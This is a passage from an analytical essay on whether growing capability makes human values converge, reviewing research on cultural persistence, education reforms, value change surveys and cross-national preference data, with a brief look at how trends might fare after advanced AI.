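If the percentages are even approximately right, heritage can last, because the plough predicted beliefs even in these families, where hardly anyone had used one. But at least half of its apparent effect was absent in people who grew up somewhere else, which suggests that much of what keeps societies different is in people's surroundings rather than their minds. A history of plough use also doesn't prevent change. Europe and its offshoots have long used the plough, and they are above average in gender equality today, although the United States ranked only 47th of 181 countries for women's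 labour force participation in 2000.

### When traditions give way

Heritage doesn't always last. The people of Tikopia, a Polynesian island, and of Peri, a village on the island of Manus, gave up their traditional practices for European ones within a generation. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) argue that some traditions persist and others collapse because a tradition is useful only while the world stays much as it was when the tradition developed.

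Their model has people choose between two actions, only one of which suits current conditions. Traditionalists copy someone from the previous generation at no cost. Everyone else pays a cost k to find out which action is right. The right action earns g, the wrong one loses g, and in each generation there is a probability p that conditions are drawn afresh. Copying works well when there are plenty of people around who have checked, so traditionalists do worse as they become more common. The population settles where both approaches pay equally, which gives

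share of traditionalists = (k − g·p) / (k·(1 − p))

as long as p is less than k/g. If g is 1 and k is 0.5, then 89 percent of people follow tradition when conditions change in one generation in ten, and 57 percent do when they change in three generations in ten.

In the formula, a more capable population has a lower k because it can more easily find out what works. If k falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while p stays at 0.1, the share of traditionalists falls from 89 to 56 percent. Path dependence should therefore weaken as people become better at learning. But everyone in the model gains and loses from the same things, so they learn how to get what they already want. The model gives no reason to expect people with different final goals to come to share goals.

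Giuliano and Nunn tested the prediction about changing conditions by reconstructing how much the climate varied across 20-year generations between 500 and 1900. People whose ancestors lived with more variation placed less importance on tradition in the World Values Survey. Polygamy, cousin marriage and women's participation in work also persisted less in countries where people had such ancestors. In the United States, children of immigrants from these countries were less likely to marry within their ancestral group or speak its language at home. Indigenous people in North America whose ancestral lands had a less stable climate were less likely to speak their traditional language.

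The results have not held up well, although the agreement between four different tests is encouraging. In *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, a replication with nearly the same title, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) compared the description of the individual-level analyses with the code and found several major inconsistencies. A published correction addressed only some of these. When the replicators changed the code to match the text, the relationship between climate and tradition became "more nuanced".

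### Neighbours are not separate evidence

Economists call research of this kind persistence studies, and most of them face a statistical objection. Neighbouring places tend to be alike in almost everything, so a hundred countries provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases would. Two maps that each vary smoothly will often match by chance. Kelly's *The standard errors of persistence* describes how regressing one pattern of artificial spatial noise on another seriously inflates the t statistic, the usual measure of how clearly a result differs from chance.

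Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how often unrelated data can appear related when neighbouring places are similar. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" score. They generated the two scores independently but made neighbouring towns realistically similar on each. Researchers usually treat a t statistic above about 2 as significant, and with unrelated data only about 5 percent of results should exceed that. Without a correction for geography, 38 percent did, and 8 percent had a t statistic above 4.

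Conley and Kelly then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 persistence studies, including the work on the plough and on climate. One of their tests replaces the historical variable with random maps that are just as smooth as the real one. In the plough study, 30 percent of the random maps produced a significant result, but only about 3 percent matched the strength of the real plough result. After they added controls for latitude and world region, the share matching it rose to between 8 and 9 percent. Those controls alone made the climate result insignificant (p = 0.28).

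With Conley and Kelly's full correction, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5 percent level and two more at the 10 percent level. They stress that an insignificant result doesn't mean history had no effect, because the data may not be good enough to measure the effect precisely.

There are some good defenses of individual studies. Conley and Kelly tested one regression from each paper and acknowledge that others may do better. Controlling for region can remove a real effect. If the plough shaped gender roles across the whole Middle East, comparing countries only within that region discards most of the evidence. Alesina and colleagues also found the same pattern among districts within countries and among ethnic groups within districts, which differences between countries cannot explain.

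The immigrant comparisons also help, because they separate people's ancestry from where they live. But they don't fully answer the objection. Daughters of Egyptian and Syrian immigrants, for example, are not independent evidence about the plough, because their parents came from neighbouring countries that share a lot of other history, which could have influenced how the parents raised them.

The same problem affects the evidence on rice and on culture zones. China's rice provinces are nearly all in the south, which differs from the north in many other ways, although comparing places along the border reduces the problem. Culture zones are large blocks of mostly adjacent countries, so they provide only a handful of independent cases. The differences between zones are not in doubt, because surveys measure them directly. It is much less certain that religion produced them, rather than something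 else the neighbours share.

### Would history have abolished slavery again?

Some present differences between societies' values may go back to events that could easily have gone another way. After 1555, German princes could choose whether their territories would be Catholic or Lutheran, and a prince's decision could fix a region's religion for centuries. Which European countries became communist after 1945 depended heavily on where the Soviet army had stopped. The evidence on communism's influence is mixed, however, since Akaliyski and Welzel found that the old division of Europe was a poor predictor of an individual country's values around 1990.

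Colonial settlements may be another case of early history shaping later values. Talhelm describes the historian David Hackett Fischer's argument that the first group to set up a region's schools and government has a lasting influence on its culture. English settlers did so in Massachusetts, and their influence survived even when people of Irish descent far outnumbered those of English descent. But Puritans also arrived first on Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century, and Giuliano and Nunn recount that they abandoned their traditional values there and took up privateering and large-scale slavery. The two colonies had very different climates and opportunities, so their histories are at least as good an example of circumstances shaping values as of first settlers shaping them.

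In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines rerunning history many times, up to today's level of technology, and asks how often slavery would still exist. He thinks it more likely than not that between 10 and 90 of a hundred such worlds would still have more than 1 percent of their people in slavery. He argues that abolition depended heavily on a particular moral campaign, which began with a small number of Quakers and might never have succeeded.

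One reply draws on research on the World Values Survey, which found that in many societies with very different starting points, people put more weight on freedom and equality as they grew richer and better educated. If modern conditions reliably produce such values, most reruns of history that reached those conditions should have produced them too, and slavery should have become hard to defend. This depends heavily on whether "today's level of technology" includes widespread wealth and education. A world with our machines but with most people poor and uneducated would lack the conditions that seem to change people's values, though such a world may not be possible if modern technology requires widespread schooling.

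This is a good reason to think values are less contingent than we would conclude from the history of abolition alone. But a regular pattern among countries that modernised later is weaker evidence about the countries that modernised first. People can explain in hindsight why post-war security produced a generation concerned with sexual freedom and the environment, but few would have predicted it. A broad trend towards individual freedom also leaves open who counts as an individual, since citizens can demand more freedom for themselves while denying it to foreigners or a despised minority.

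Some twentieth-century cases also fit the reply poorly. Welzel notes that Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all seemed for a time to be modernising successfully without democracy. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each held millions of people in forced labour while running an industrial economy. Germany stopped because it lost the war, not because wealth had changed its people's minds. If the war had ended differently, slavery on the scale MacAskill discusses might have lasted much longer in a technologically advanced state, though nobody can say how long.

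Surveys cannot settle whether abolition depended on the course history took, because they began in 1981, long after abolition had spread through most of the world. The countries they follow share a single history, in which Britain turned against the slave trade and used its navy and diplomacy to press others to do the same. They are therefore not independent tests, just as neighbouring countries are not independent tests of the plough's influence. The survey evidence gives fairly good grounds for expecting some rise in emancipative values wherever people become secure and educated, but much weaker grounds for assuming that every modern society would have given up slavery.

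## Whether growing capability caused the shared changes

Premise 3 is that growing capability caused the shared changes in values. Growing capability can mean understanding the world better or being able to do more in it, and the two could affect values differently. If people became more tolerant because wealth made them safe, not because they understood more, Premise 3 would be true in a loose sense, but the pattern would extend only to agents whose values respond to safety as people's do.

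### Five possible causes

The shared changes would best support the convergence claim if they happened because people learned more, reasoned better and came to see some of their old values as mistaken. Inglehart argues instead that growing up secure changes what people care about, whatever they have learned.

The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), looks instead at how a society gets its food and energy. Foragers move often and own little, so they can hardly support a ruling class, and they mostly value equality. Farming societies depend on heavy labour and control of land, and their people tend to accept the authority of kings, masters and husbands. Economies that run on fossil fuels work better with educated people who can change jobs and spend their own wages, so hierarchy is no longer useful. Morris thinks that societies whose values suit their source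 of energy outcompete those whose values don't.

Values can also spread by contact, when people imitate a rich country, trade with it or give in to its demands. Societies with certain values might also grow faster or win more wars than others. Suppose two societies have equal populations and average scores of 0.8 and 0.2 on some value. If the first society's population triples and nothing else changes, the average across both rises from 0.5 to 0.65 without anyone changing their mind.

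| Possible cause | Where values should change most |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | Where people learn more and reason better, whatever their income |
| Material security | Where children grow up safe, whatever work their parents do |
| Ways of producing food and energy | Where people's work changes, whatever they know |
| Contact and pressure | Where a society admires or depends on a liberal power |
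| Selection among societies | In the world as a whole, more than within any one society |

Several of these could operate at once. Selection cannot directly explain the survey trends, because researchers counted each country once and found values changing within countries. But selection may have determined which countries were rich and powerful enough by 1981 for others to copy.

Morris's history also counts against a simple link between capability and liberal values. Early farming states had writing, cities and far more energy per person than foragers did, so they were more capable by any ordinary measure. Yet for thousands of years their people accepted much more inequality than foragers did.

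### Huemer's argument from moral progress

The philosopher Michael Huemer gives the fullest defence of the knowledge account in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He argues that societies have become more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct and people have gradually discovered this. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion.

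Huemer's evidence covers a much longer period than the surveys do. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has now outlawed slavery, which Aristotle and biblical writers accepted. There were no real democracies in 1800, and about half the world's countries are democracies now. He thinks attitudes changed along with practices. In 1804 a sitting American vice president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over some insulting remarks, which would be unthinkable today.

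Huemer then tries to rule out other explanations. Genetic change is far too slow, since racial segregation lost its respectability in the United States within a few decades. Random cultural drift would not move values on so many issues in the same direction for centuries in nearly every society. The needs of an industrial economy might explain why slavery ended, but he doubts that women's suffrage, democracy and revulsion at torture, which spread at the same time, each had its own economic cause. If people were discovering moral truths, however, we would expect roughly what happened in astronomy and medicine, where early societies held widely different beliefs and later ones gradually settled on the same answers.

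He also considers the idea that people have an inborn tendency to become liberal when they are secure, and objects that aristocrats were rich and safe but oppressed everyone else. This counts against the view that each person's own comfort shapes their values. It is weaker evidence against Welzel's view that the resources people share with the rest of their society matter more than their private wealth. Alexander and colleagues found that pattern in attitudes to sexual freedom.

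The changes Huemer lists influenced one another, so the coincidence that troubles him is smaller than it looks. Slavery in the Americas was a racist institution, so attacks on one were often attacks on the other. Campaigners for women and for racial minorities borrowed each other's appeals to rights, and colonies that won independence inspired others to seek it. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations, after a war that had affected most of them. When countries reach the same view after talking to one another, their agreement is weaker evidence of discovery than if each had reached it alone.

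Timing is also a problem for Huemer. People had argued against slavery long before abolition succeeded, so the insight that slavery is wrong cannot alone explain why abolition succeeded when it did. He can answer that societies overcome their biases slowly, but then something else, perhaps an economy that could run on wage labour, has to explain the timing.

Reasoning could have contributed a great deal to the shared changes without uncovering any moral facts. Someone who thinks their own group deserves certain rights may have to explain why another group does not, and may extend the rights if they cannot name a relevant difference. Better thinking does change values in this way, but the result depends on the values a person starts with. Someone who thinks nobody has any rights is already consistent, so the same reasoning would not lead them to extend any. Two agents could therefore remove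 every inconsistency from their values and still disagree.

The comparison with science also fits the survey record poorly. Beliefs about astronomy move closer together across countries once people see the evidence, but Jackson and Medvedev found that national values moved apart between 1981 and 2022, most of all on questions that track emancipative values. Huemer expects convergence over centuries or millennia, so forty years of divergence do not refute him, but his theory would not lead us to expect divergence during such rapid growth in schooling and communication.

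Huemer's list of changes may also be selective. He finds it difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest some possible examples of moral decline in their essay *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. Imprisonment has also risen enormously. They accept that people can dispute each example, and several concern practices more than attitudes. Their more general point is harder to answer. We got our values from the process we are judging, so we would probably see it as progress wherever it had led.

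### Intelligence and liberal attitudes

If better understanding changes values, more intelligent people should tend to hold different values from others in the same society. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) tested this by comparing general intelligence (what different mental tests measure in common) at age ten with social attitudes at thirty in 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Children who scored higher were much more likely, as adults, to oppose racism, support working women, hold socially liberal views and trust democracy. Educational qualifications accounted for part of the link, and occupational class for none of it.

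The children took the tests twenty years before their attitudes were measured, so their adult opinions cannot have affected their scores. Family background might still have affected both the scores and the opinions. Bright children may also be quicker to learn which opinions the educated people around them approve of, and in Britain in 2000 those opinions were liberal. If so, the same children might have learned to defend hierarchy skilfully in a society that admired it.

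Not every study finds this link. *Does social intolerance vary according to cognitive styles, genetic cognitive capacity, or education?*, an analysis of the Young Finns Study, followed between 960 and 1,679 Finns over fifteen years. Neither their performance on cognitive tests nor a genetic score for cognitive potential predicted how intolerant they were, but less flexible people were more intolerant. The Finnish participants were fewer and took the cognitive tests as adults, so this result does not directly contradict the British one, but it makes it hard to treat the British result as a general law.

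*Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* reports that several studies in the United States, Sweden and Denmark linked higher intelligence to opposition to redistribution or regulation, though findings are inconsistent. A person who favours both sexual freedom and free markets could be called a consistent liberal, but intelligent people also tend to earn more, and so have more to lose from redistribution.

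### What an extra year of school does

Comparing educated and uneducated people has the same problem with family background. Studying a change in the school-leaving age can avoid this problem. People born just before the cut-off date for the change could leave at fourteen, say, while those born just after had to stay until fifteen, and the two groups should otherwise be nearly identical. Any jump in attitudes at the cut-off is then probably due to the reform.

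Lindskog and Carelli (2024), in *Children of the State*, applied this method to 19 reforms in 15 European countries. The reforms added only about four months of schooling on average, because many children would have stayed in school anyway. Opposition to autocratic leadership, which they measured by attitudes to obedience and loyalty to leaders, rose by 0.13 on a five-point scale.

That is a small change, but it is large for four months of school. If the extra time caused all of it, a full year would shift attitudes by about 9 percent of the scale's length. In Lindskog and Carelli's ordinary comparison of 49,469 people, a difference of one education level, out of seven, was associated with a difference of only about 4 percent. The reforms may have had unusually large effects on the children who would otherwise have left school, they may have changed more than the number of years of schooling,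 or the estimate may be too high.

Lindskog and Carelli's more important finding is that the effect depended on the kind of school system. In the 13 reforms under democratic systems, the estimate was again 0.13. In the six under autocratic systems, which included communist Poland and Franco's Spain, it was −0.09 and indistinguishable from zero. The second estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 2,542 people. But the larger comparison showed a similar pattern, with the association between education and opposition to autocratic leadership a little over half as strong among people who grew up with an authoritarian curriculum. They also describe a study in China, where a new ideological curriculum moved students' views in the direction the government intended.

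If schooling worked mainly by helping people see the truth about politics, it should have a similar effect wherever it teaches people to read and reason. An effect that depends on the curriculum looks more like socialisation. Haftel and Solodoch's study of reforms in 21 countries also points to socialisation. More schooling raised support for international organisations, and their data on curricula and textbooks suggest this happened mostly because schools passed on cosmopolitan values. A defender of the knowledge account can reply that authoritarian schools discourage the reasoning that would change people's minds, and these studies cannot rule that out.

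Results also vary with the attitude measured. Le and Nguyen (2019), in *Education and Political Engagement*, used education reforms in 39 countries and found that schooling increased political knowledge and support for political freedoms, but did not move people towards the left or the right.

d'Hombres and Nunziata's *Wish You Were Here?* (2015) used education reforms from the 1960s to the 1990s and found that schooling made Europeans more positive about immigrants. In West Germany, *Does Education Affect Attitudes Towards Immigration?* (2018) found that an extra year of schooling cut the share of people who were very concerned about immigration by about six percentage points. But Finseraas and colleagues' *Does education affect immigration attitudes?* found that a Norwegian reform adding two compulsory years made no significant difference. That reform mainly affected people who would have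 had the least schooling, so the result doesn't show whether education matters at higher levels.

Most of the difference in cultural attitudes between graduates and other people seems to exist before university. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (Simon, 2022) compared British siblings, who share most of their family background, on their attitudes to gender roles, the environment and the economy. Comparing siblings reduced the apparent effect of a degree on cultural attitudes by at least 70 percent, and the remaining effect was not always in a liberal direction. Even that remainder may not all be due to the degree, because siblings still differ in ways that affect who goes to university.

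Where education is associated with liberal attitudes, the strength of the link depends on what people already value. *More Educated, More Pro-Immigration?* (Dražanová, 2025) analysed 363,672 survey responses from 27 European countries. Education was associated with more favourable views of immigration, especially among people who trusted others and cared about others' welfare, and less so among people short of money. Dražanová also notes that educated people may be more aware of which answer sounds respectable.

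By a rough calculation, schooling's effect on the people who receive it can explain little of the recent trend. In eleven postindustrial societies, acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce rose by about 1.8 points on the surveys' ten-point scale between 1981 and 2008. Rigoli found that in rich countries, answers to such questions differed by 0.48 points per level of education. To produce the whole change, average education would have had to rise by nearly four levels in 27 years, or by about twelve if only 30 percent of Rigoli's difference is causal, as Simon's sibling comparison would suggest. Neither rise is possible. Education could have had a larger influence through society as a whole, if a growing class of graduates wrote the laws and television programmes that changed everyone's views, but in that case most people changed their views by learning from others.

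### Cases that separate the causes

Events after the collapse of communism help to separate the effects of security from those of knowledge. Individualist values declined in countries such as Armenia and Ukraine when life there became less secure, even though people still had the knowledge they had gained at school. This decline is hard to explain if people had become liberal by discovering that liberal values were correct.

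A government with enough oil can make its citizens secure and build schools for them without needing most of them to work in factories or offices. Saudi Arabia and Qatar did this and remained very religious, as we would expect if new kinds of work, rather than security, change values. The political scientist Michael Ross argues in *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008) that oil production keeps women out of paid work, which reduces their political influence and leaves patriarchal norms in place. He blames oil more than Islam, partly because women also lag behind in oil-producing countries elsewhere. These cases are inconclusive, though, because the Gulf states' wealth may be too recent to show its effects.

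The rich societies of East Asia are also a problem for the production account. Japan and Hong Kong have service economies, long life expectancy and students who do very well on international tests. On this account, security, modern work and knowledge should have made them resemble rich Western societies. They are fairly secular, as those societies are, but resemble them less in how much they value individual choice. Talhelm describes a study of 39 cultures in which Japanese respondents ranked last in their chances of getting to know strangers and their freedom to choose whom they associate with. Japan's universities have laboratories, doctoral students and tenure like American ones, but they more often hire their own graduates, and pay depends more on seniority. The same institutions can evidently work with quite different expectations about loyalty and choice.

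Talhelm points out that education and urbanisation became more equal across countries during the decades of the World Values Survey. Income inequality between nations also fell, while foreign investment and tourism grew. If any of these changes affected values in the same way everywhere, values should have converged too, unless the effect takes a long time, but they diverged. Whatever pushes values in a common direction must therefore be acting together with something that differs between societies.

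Contact and pressure changed some values. Britain pressed other countries to abandon slavery, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. MacAskill and Moorhouse add the case of the Mormon Church, which had defended polygamy as a religious duty. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, its president announced a divine revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. People who conform under pressure can raise children who believe sincerely. But among the countries around the European Union, membership explained little of the change once Akaliyski and Welzel accounted for development and starting values.

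### Whether wealth or values came first

A cause has to come before its effect, so researchers have also looked at the order of events. The basic method is to fit two equations to a long series of data:

values next decade = a × values now + b × wealth now

wealth next decade = c × wealth now + d × values now

If b is clearly positive and d is about zero, wealth predicts later values but values do not predict later wealth. If d is clearly positive and b is about zero, values seem to change before wealth does.

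In *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century* (2018), Damian Ruck, Alexander Bentley and Daniel Lawson found that secularisation generally came before economic growth, and that tolerance for individual rights predicted growth even better. They used the birth years of people in recent surveys to reconstruct a hundred years of values and compared them with each country's economic output, decade by decade. Both results held when they controlled for education and shared cultural heritage.

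In Welzel's similar reconstruction, resources increased before values changed. Both reconstructions are unreliable if people's values change after youth. The two studies also measured different things. Welzel's resources include education and connections with other people as well as income, so schooling could have changed values first, and the new values could then have encouraged economic growth. That would explain much of the disagreement, although Ruck and colleagues' controls for education suggest it doesn't explain all of it.

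The order of two changes alone also doesn't show that the first caused the second. Suppose the spread of newspapers changes people's values after ten years and raises their incomes after thirty. Values will then predict later growth without causing any of it.

In *Individualism, innovation, and long-run growth* (2011), the economists Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Gérard Roland found that countries with more individualist cultures had grown faster over the long run. They argued that such cultures give status to people who stand out, which encourages innovation. To check that wealth had not simply produced the individualism, they used genetic differences between populations, such as the frequency of blood types, as a stand-in for cultural distance, since blood types do not change when a country gets rich. But distantly related populations also tend to differ in geography and political history, either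 of which could affect income independently of individualism.

Over short periods, the economy seems to change first. Talhelm reports some evidence that changes in the American economy predict divorce and living alone better five years later than one year later. Wealth and values probably affect each other, with schooling affecting both. But if values often come first, growing wealth cannot be the only reason societies' values changed in the same direction. Selection would then be more plausible, because societies that happened to hold values that favored growth would have become the rich ones that others imitated.

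Premise 3 therefore has some support in its loose form. Security and changes in work, both products of growing capability, probably account for a good part of the shift, and contact spread it further. The evidence that better understanding changed values directly is much weaker. The effects of better understanding on individuals are mostly small, vary between countries, and depend on what schools teach.

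### Would the trend outlast human labour?

These causes also matter for whether the trend would continue in a world with much more capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what might happen after artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the work people do. They give three explanations of past moral convergence that do not involve moral insight:

- The world may have seen one large wave of liberal values that could easily have been a different wave. If China had industrialised first, or Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be less individualistic or more authoritarian.
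- Liberal and egalitarian values may suit a postindustrial economy, perhaps because societies that hold them do better economically.
- Globalisation may have rewarded countries for conforming, since shared values make trade easier and war less likely.

They argue that none of these gives us reason to expect further moral progress. A historical accident has no tendency to recur. If human labour becomes worthless, the economy may no longer favour governments that educate their people and let them choose their work. Conformity can spread whatever values the powerful hold.

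Oil states offer a partial test of the argument about labour, which is the most distinctive of the three. Their governments already depend less than others on what citizens produce, and several have stayed authoritarian and patriarchal. Norway is a counterexample. It found large oil fields in 1969 and is still a democracy, with some of the most secular and individualist values in the world. Perhaps a society that is already liberal can stay liberal when it stops needing its people's labour, while an illiberal one faces less pressure to change. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and there has never been a modern economy in which human work has no value.

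MacAskill and Moorhouse's list also leaves out material security. If Inglehart is right, people liberalise because they grow up safe, and it may not matter whether that safety comes from wages, a pension or a share of what machines produce. The trend could then continue after human labour lost its value, if ordinary people received enough of the new wealth and could count on keeping it. If a few owners kept nearly everything, his theory would predict a return to survival values. Pressure to conform might also persist, since a single dominant state or company could impose more uniformity than trade did, although its values might not be liberal.

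Insight may still have caused some past progress, and may cause more. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that advanced AI could greatly improve moral reasoning, but they doubt that this would lead people to agree. Much past progress came from groups who protested on their own behalf, which chickens cannot do, and designers could build digital minds that never protest. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people have so far done very little moral reflection, so views that are close now could move far apart with more of it. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

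How much the comparison proves depends on whether reflection pulls people towards the same conclusions. In the earlier formula for catching up, β is the fraction of the remaining distance to a shared destination that each economy closes in a given period. Here, thinkers replace economies, and the destination is the conclusions they would come to share. If β is zero and each step of reflection is random, the typical distance between thinkers keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the number of steps. If β is even slightly above zero, the distance eventually stops growing. Huemer's moral truths would raise β above zero if people could detect them. We can't estimate β well from the historical record, because security, work and pressure from other countries were changing people's values while they were learning to reason.

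## Whether the values that changed are final goals

Premise 4 is that the values that changed are final goals, which people want for their own sake. Surveys can't show this directly, because they record what people approve of but not why. Approval of a practice depends both on what someone wants and on what they think the practice leads to. Roughly,

approval = g₁ × e₁ + g₂ × e₂ + …

where each g is how much the person cares about some outcome for its own sake, and each e is how far they think the practice brings that outcome about.

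Suppose a mother cares about her son earning a good living (a weight of 1) and cares a little about obedience in itself (0.2). If she thinks obedience greatly improves his prospects (0.8), her approval of it is 1 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If she comes to think it hardly helps him (0.1), her approval falls to 0.3, even though she cares about his living and about obedience in itself as much as before.

### Three survey questions

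The evidence that values change rests on changes in how people answer certain questions. Each change may reflect a new final goal, a new belief about consequences, or a new ranking of goals people already had.

| Question | New final goal | New belief | New ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an especially important quality in children? | Parents no longer want obedience for its own sake | Parents think employers now prefer initiative | Parents still want obedience but now want independence more |
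| Can divorce be justified? | People no longer value lifelong marriage in itself | People think a divorced woman can now support her children | People still value marriage but put a spouse's happiness first |
| How important is God in your life? | People no longer want to serve God | People no longer believe that God exists | People believe as before but give more of their lives to other things |

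Changes in how often people choose obedience likely reflect a new ranking of qualities, because the survey question limits their choices. Interviewers show people a list of qualities that children might learn at home and let them choose up to five, so someone who adds independence may have to drop obedience without caring any less about it.

Thrift is on the same list, and *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared how often adults chose it with a direct measure of their own patience. Across 60 countries the correlation was only 0.09. People in richer countries chose thrift less often, even though they were more patient on the direct measure. So the qualities adults want children to learn are a poor guide to what the adults themselves want, at least for thrift, and the same may well be true of obedience.

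Alexander and colleagues argue that traditional family norms, including the norm against divorce, once served a purpose. High fertility under male control helped a family line survive when many children died and most people were poor. If people held these norms only for that reason, acceptance of divorce should rise wherever life becomes longer and safer. But better opportunities raised support for sexual freedoms only where people also became less religious. Devout people evidently keep the norm after it stops being useful, either because they value marriage in itself or because they think God forbids divorce.

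The question about God looks most like a question about a final goal, since many believers would say they worship God for God's sake. Alexander and colleagues suggest that religion has a more practical appeal, in that a promise of salvation makes a hard life easier to accept. Loss of belief changes goals in a different way. A woman who wanted to obey God and then concludes that there is no God loses her goal because she changed her mind about a fact. If better understanding changes goals in this way, it can change only goals that depend on facts. It would not change the goal of someone who wants to count the grains of sand on a beach, because that goal doesn't rest on a factual mistake.

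### Why people come to value freedom

Welzel's explanation of the trend favors the instrumental reading for much of it, because he thinks people come to value freedoms when freedoms become useful to them. *Agency, Values, and Well-Being* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2010) describes this process in four steps. Circumstances determine which opportunities are useful. People come to value the useful ones, their values lead them to live in certain ways, and they feel satisfied if they succeed. Farmers value land, for example, and people without pensions value having many children, who can support them in old age. A degree is of little use in a farming society because there are few jobs for graduates.

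Welzel and Inglehart describe the whole process as people changing their strategies for maximising happiness, which would leave the final goal unchanged. Once they have pensions, a couple may want two children instead of six, but they still want a secure old age. Similarly, a woman may start to care about the right to choose her work once there are jobs to choose from. If all the changes were like this, people's final goals would have been much alike before anyone grew rich, and growing capability would not have made them converge.

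Inglehart's idea that people give priority to what they lack also works without any change in final goals. Suppose a person's well-being is

3 × ln(security) + ln(freedom)

An extra unit of security is then worth about 3 divided by the amount they already have, and an extra unit of freedom about 1 divided by the amount they have. When they have one unit of each, more security is worth three times as much to them as more freedom. If their security rises to 10 while their freedom stays at one, more security is worth only 0.3 times as much as more freedom. They would switch from putting order first to putting free speech first, even though the formula hadn't changed. Someone with an 8 in place of the 3 would make the same switch, so these two people could give the same survey answers both times even though one gives security much more weight.

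A good objection to reading all of the change this way is that a value can spread because it is useful without anyone holding it for that reason. Parents' love for their children evolved because it helped genes survive, but parents don't love their children in order to help their genes survive. Welzel and Inglehart themselves say that people absorb most of their values unconsciously while growing up and find arguments for them afterwards. Someone raised to value freedom may want it for its own sake, even if her grandparents wanted it only for what it let them do.

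How values respond when circumstances change gives some indication of how often people hold them for their own sake. The European cohorts that Inglehart studied kept their priorities for about thirty years, and some children of immigrants hold beliefs about gender that arose in farming societies they never lived in. Both findings suggest that people come to hold values for their own sake. But individualist values declined within two decades in Armenia and Ukraine after life there became less secure, which is easier to explain if many people held those values because they were useful.

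*Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that people care about freedom in itself. In the study, 4,902 people in ten countries compared the sets of options open to others. An overwhelming majority valued freedom for more than its usefulness, and the result was similar across countries. This makes it hard to treat freedom as only a means. It is weaker evidence that the trend consists of people acquiring a new final goal, because the study was not designed to follow people over time. If people in very different societies already value freedom for its own sake, its usefulness or priority may be what rises with wealth.

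Happiness may not be the constant final goal that Welzel and Inglehart's account requires. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that many societies do not rank happiness among their top values and that not everyone wants as much of it as possible. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) People in different societies could therefore adopt similar freedoms to pursue different final goals.

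Some of the change is probably in final goals, especially among people who grew up with the new values, but nobody has measured how much. The evidence doesn't establish premise 4, and the leading explanation of the trend doesn't depend on it.

### What most people already value

Final goals could be widely shared even if they have changed little. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found surprising agreement across nations about which values matter most. People rated each of 56 or 57 values as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 for values they opposed to 7 for those of supreme importance. Schwartz and Bardi grouped most of the values into ten types. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, then repeated the analysis with about 14,000 teachers from 56 nations and 19,000 students from 54.

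On average, all three groups rated benevolence (honesty, loyalty and helpfulness towards people one is close to) highest. Self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) came next, and power over people and resources came last. In the 13 nations, the average correlation between one nation's ratings and the mean of the others was 0.92.

Two groups can differ greatly despite a correlation this high, because it compares only ten numbers and nearly everyone puts power near the bottom. Teachers' and students' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. Teachers in Singapore rated security highest and self-direction unusually low. American students ranked universalism only seventh.

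The shared ranking also gives little support to the idea that capability produces agreement. Schwartz and Bardi found that, outside Africa, a nation's level of industrialisation was at most weakly related to how closely the nation matched that ranking.

Two people can give identical ratings and still want incompatible things. If both put benevolence first, each wants their own family to prosper. They have the same kind of goal, but if their families are competing for one job, at most one family can get it.

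Falk and colleagues measured preferences more concretely, in a 2012 survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. They measured patience with a series of imaginary choices between money today and a larger sum in a year, and risk-taking with choices between a certain payment and an even chance of a larger one. To measure altruism, they asked people how much of a windfall, worth 1,000 euros in the original version, they would give to a good cause. Each measure also included people's ratings of themselves. Falk and colleagues had chosen the questions that best predicted behaviour in experiments with real stakes.

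They then calculated how much of the variation between individuals came from differences between country averages. Random error in people's answers makes this share look too small, so the last column shows a deliberately high estimate of three times the measured share.

| Preference | Between countries | Within countries | Between countries, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% | about 40% |
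| Risk-taking | 9.0% | 91.0% | about 27% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% | about 37% |

Falk and colleagues are confident that differences between countries make up no more than half of the true variation in these preferences. At least half of the variation would therefore remain if every country had the same average. On the measured figures, two people from the same country typically differ in patience about 93 percent as much as two people chosen from anywhere. People who live under the same laws, with similar schools and the same national wealth, evidently still want quite different things.

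In almost every country in the survey, people who said they were good at maths were more patient, more willing to take risks and more altruistic. They were also readier to punish unfairness and take revenge. These links count a little against the view that intelligence and goals are independent, but they are small. One extra point on the eleven-point maths scale went with an increase of only 0.044 standard deviations in altruism. People who rate themselves highly at maths may also rate themselves highly on other things. And a difference in averages doesn't show that more able people agree with one another more.

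### One species in many countries
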